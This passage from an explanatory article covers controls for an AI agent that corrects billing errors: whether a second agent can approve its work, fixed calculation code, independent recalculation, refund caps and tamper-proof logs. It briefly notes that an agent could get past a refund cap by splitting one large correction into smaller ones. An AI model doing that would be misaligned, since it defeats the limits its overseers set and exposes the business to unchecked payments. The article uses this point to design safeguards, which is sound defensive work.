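None of these rules expressly requires a named person to approve each routine repair, but they require people to take responsibility for the controls. DORA also requires those who approve a change to be independent of those who make it. A company that wants an agent to correct its bills has to decide whether software can provide that independence.

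### Can a second agent approve the first one's work?

*Segregation of duties* is the rule that whoever makes a change may not also approve it. It guards against mistakes and against fraud, such as an employee issuing a refund to herself and approving it. None of the rules above directly covers whether one agent may approve another's change, and their wording can be read two ways.

On the permissive reading, the check only has to be independent and effective. DORA refers to independent functions, not separate people. COSO calls for independent validation of AI-related changes, which may be "human or automated", and lists comparing the outputs of independent models as one way to check AI. AS 2201 accepts automated controls and often classes them as lower risk. A second agent might therefore satisfy the rule if it has its own identity, cannot issue refunds and is managed by a different team.

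On the strict reading, an agent can't be the second party because it has no authority of its own and can't be held accountable for a decision. AS 2201 refers to *persons* with the authority and competence to perform a control. It also treats automation favourably on the basis that programs are stable, and language models are not. COSO mentions automated validation for changes to AI systems, such as a new prompt or model, which only indirectly supports letting an agent approve a refund. COSO also warns that workflows run by agents can create hidden conflicts between duties. An administrator who can change the instructions of both the agent that makes refunds and the agent that approves them controls both steps, even if the log shows two separate agents.

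The permissive reading fits the wording of DORA slightly better, but many companies would not meet its conditions. The shop would have to separate both the two agents and the people who control them. It would also have to show that the agents don't make the same mistakes, but the models that Wan and colleagues tested often failed on the same tasks.

Suppose the first agent gets 1% of corrections wrong and the second catches 90% of independent mistakes. If all the mistakes are independent, 0.1% of corrections will be wrong and go undetected. But if half the mistakes come from something both agents use, such as a wrong tax table, the second agent will miss all of that half, and the undetected share rises to 0.55%. Both rates exceed the shop's 0.04% limit for the billing rerun, so the second agent's check isn't enough on its own in either case.

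Until a regulator or auditor accepts a second agent as an approver, the company should treat the agent as an additional check and have a person or a fixed program perform the control the company relies on. Asking the auditor before introducing the agent takes less work than arguing about it at the end of the year.

### Making an automated correction auditable

The shop could still automate most of the tax correction. A design that an auditor could test might work like this:

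1. The agent finds the wrong tax rate and proposes a correction, but it can't edit the rate or move money.
2. A fixed program calculates the reversing entries and the $5 refunds.
3. A separate program recalculates what each customer should have paid.
4. The payment system compares the refunds with limits that the agent can't change.
5. The finance manager examines the totals and approves them, and the payment system sends each refund once.

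#### Fixed calculation code

The agent chooses which correction to propose, but a tested program does the arithmetic, so the same invoices and tax rate always give the same refunds. An auditor can also benchmark the program. COSO similarly advises companies to consider whether ordinary automation would be more reliable before using generative AI. If the agent writes new code for each correction, someone has to review and test that code each time, which removes much of the benefit.

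#### Independent recalculation

The second program should start from the orders and take the tax rate from a different source, such as the tax authority's published rate. If both programs use the shop's own table, both will calculate $60.

A reviewer who checks a sample by hand also has to choose the right thing to sample. If she picks 50 invoices from the agent's rerun, all 50 will be correct, because each one charges $55. If she instead samples customers and adds up what each has paid, she will find an error with the first one.

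#### Limits on amounts

A limit per invoice would not have stopped the double billing, since $55 is an ordinary amount, so the shop also needs limits on the whole correction. Correcting a tax rate that was too high should reduce the total charged, so the payment system could reject any such correction that increases it. It could also cap the night's refunds at, say, $60,000. The cap has to apply to the running total, or an agent could exceed it by splitting one large correction into several small ones. Changing a limit should require approval from someone who doesn't operate the agent.

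#### Complete logs

For important uses, COSO suggests recording prompts, outputs, system messages, the model's version and settings, and the tools it used. The shop should also record the old and new values of every record, the key of every payment, and the evidence the finance manager saw before she approved. The agent must not be able to edit these logs.

An auditor may be unable to reproduce the agent's reasoning even with a full log, but she can reproduce the refunds if the shop has kept the original orders, the tax rate and the exact version of the program.

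#### An accountable owner

The owner needs the authority to stop the agent, change its limits and refuse its corrections. For billing, the owner should be someone in finance, because an engineer may not notice that a night's sales are twice what they should be. The owner can't also be the only person who configures the agent, or the shop would lose its segregation of duties.

A very small company may not have enough staff to separate these roles. AS 2201 allows such companies to use alternative controls, which the auditor must evaluate. For example, the shop's founder might compare each night's payments with the orders herself, using a report that comes directly from the card processor.
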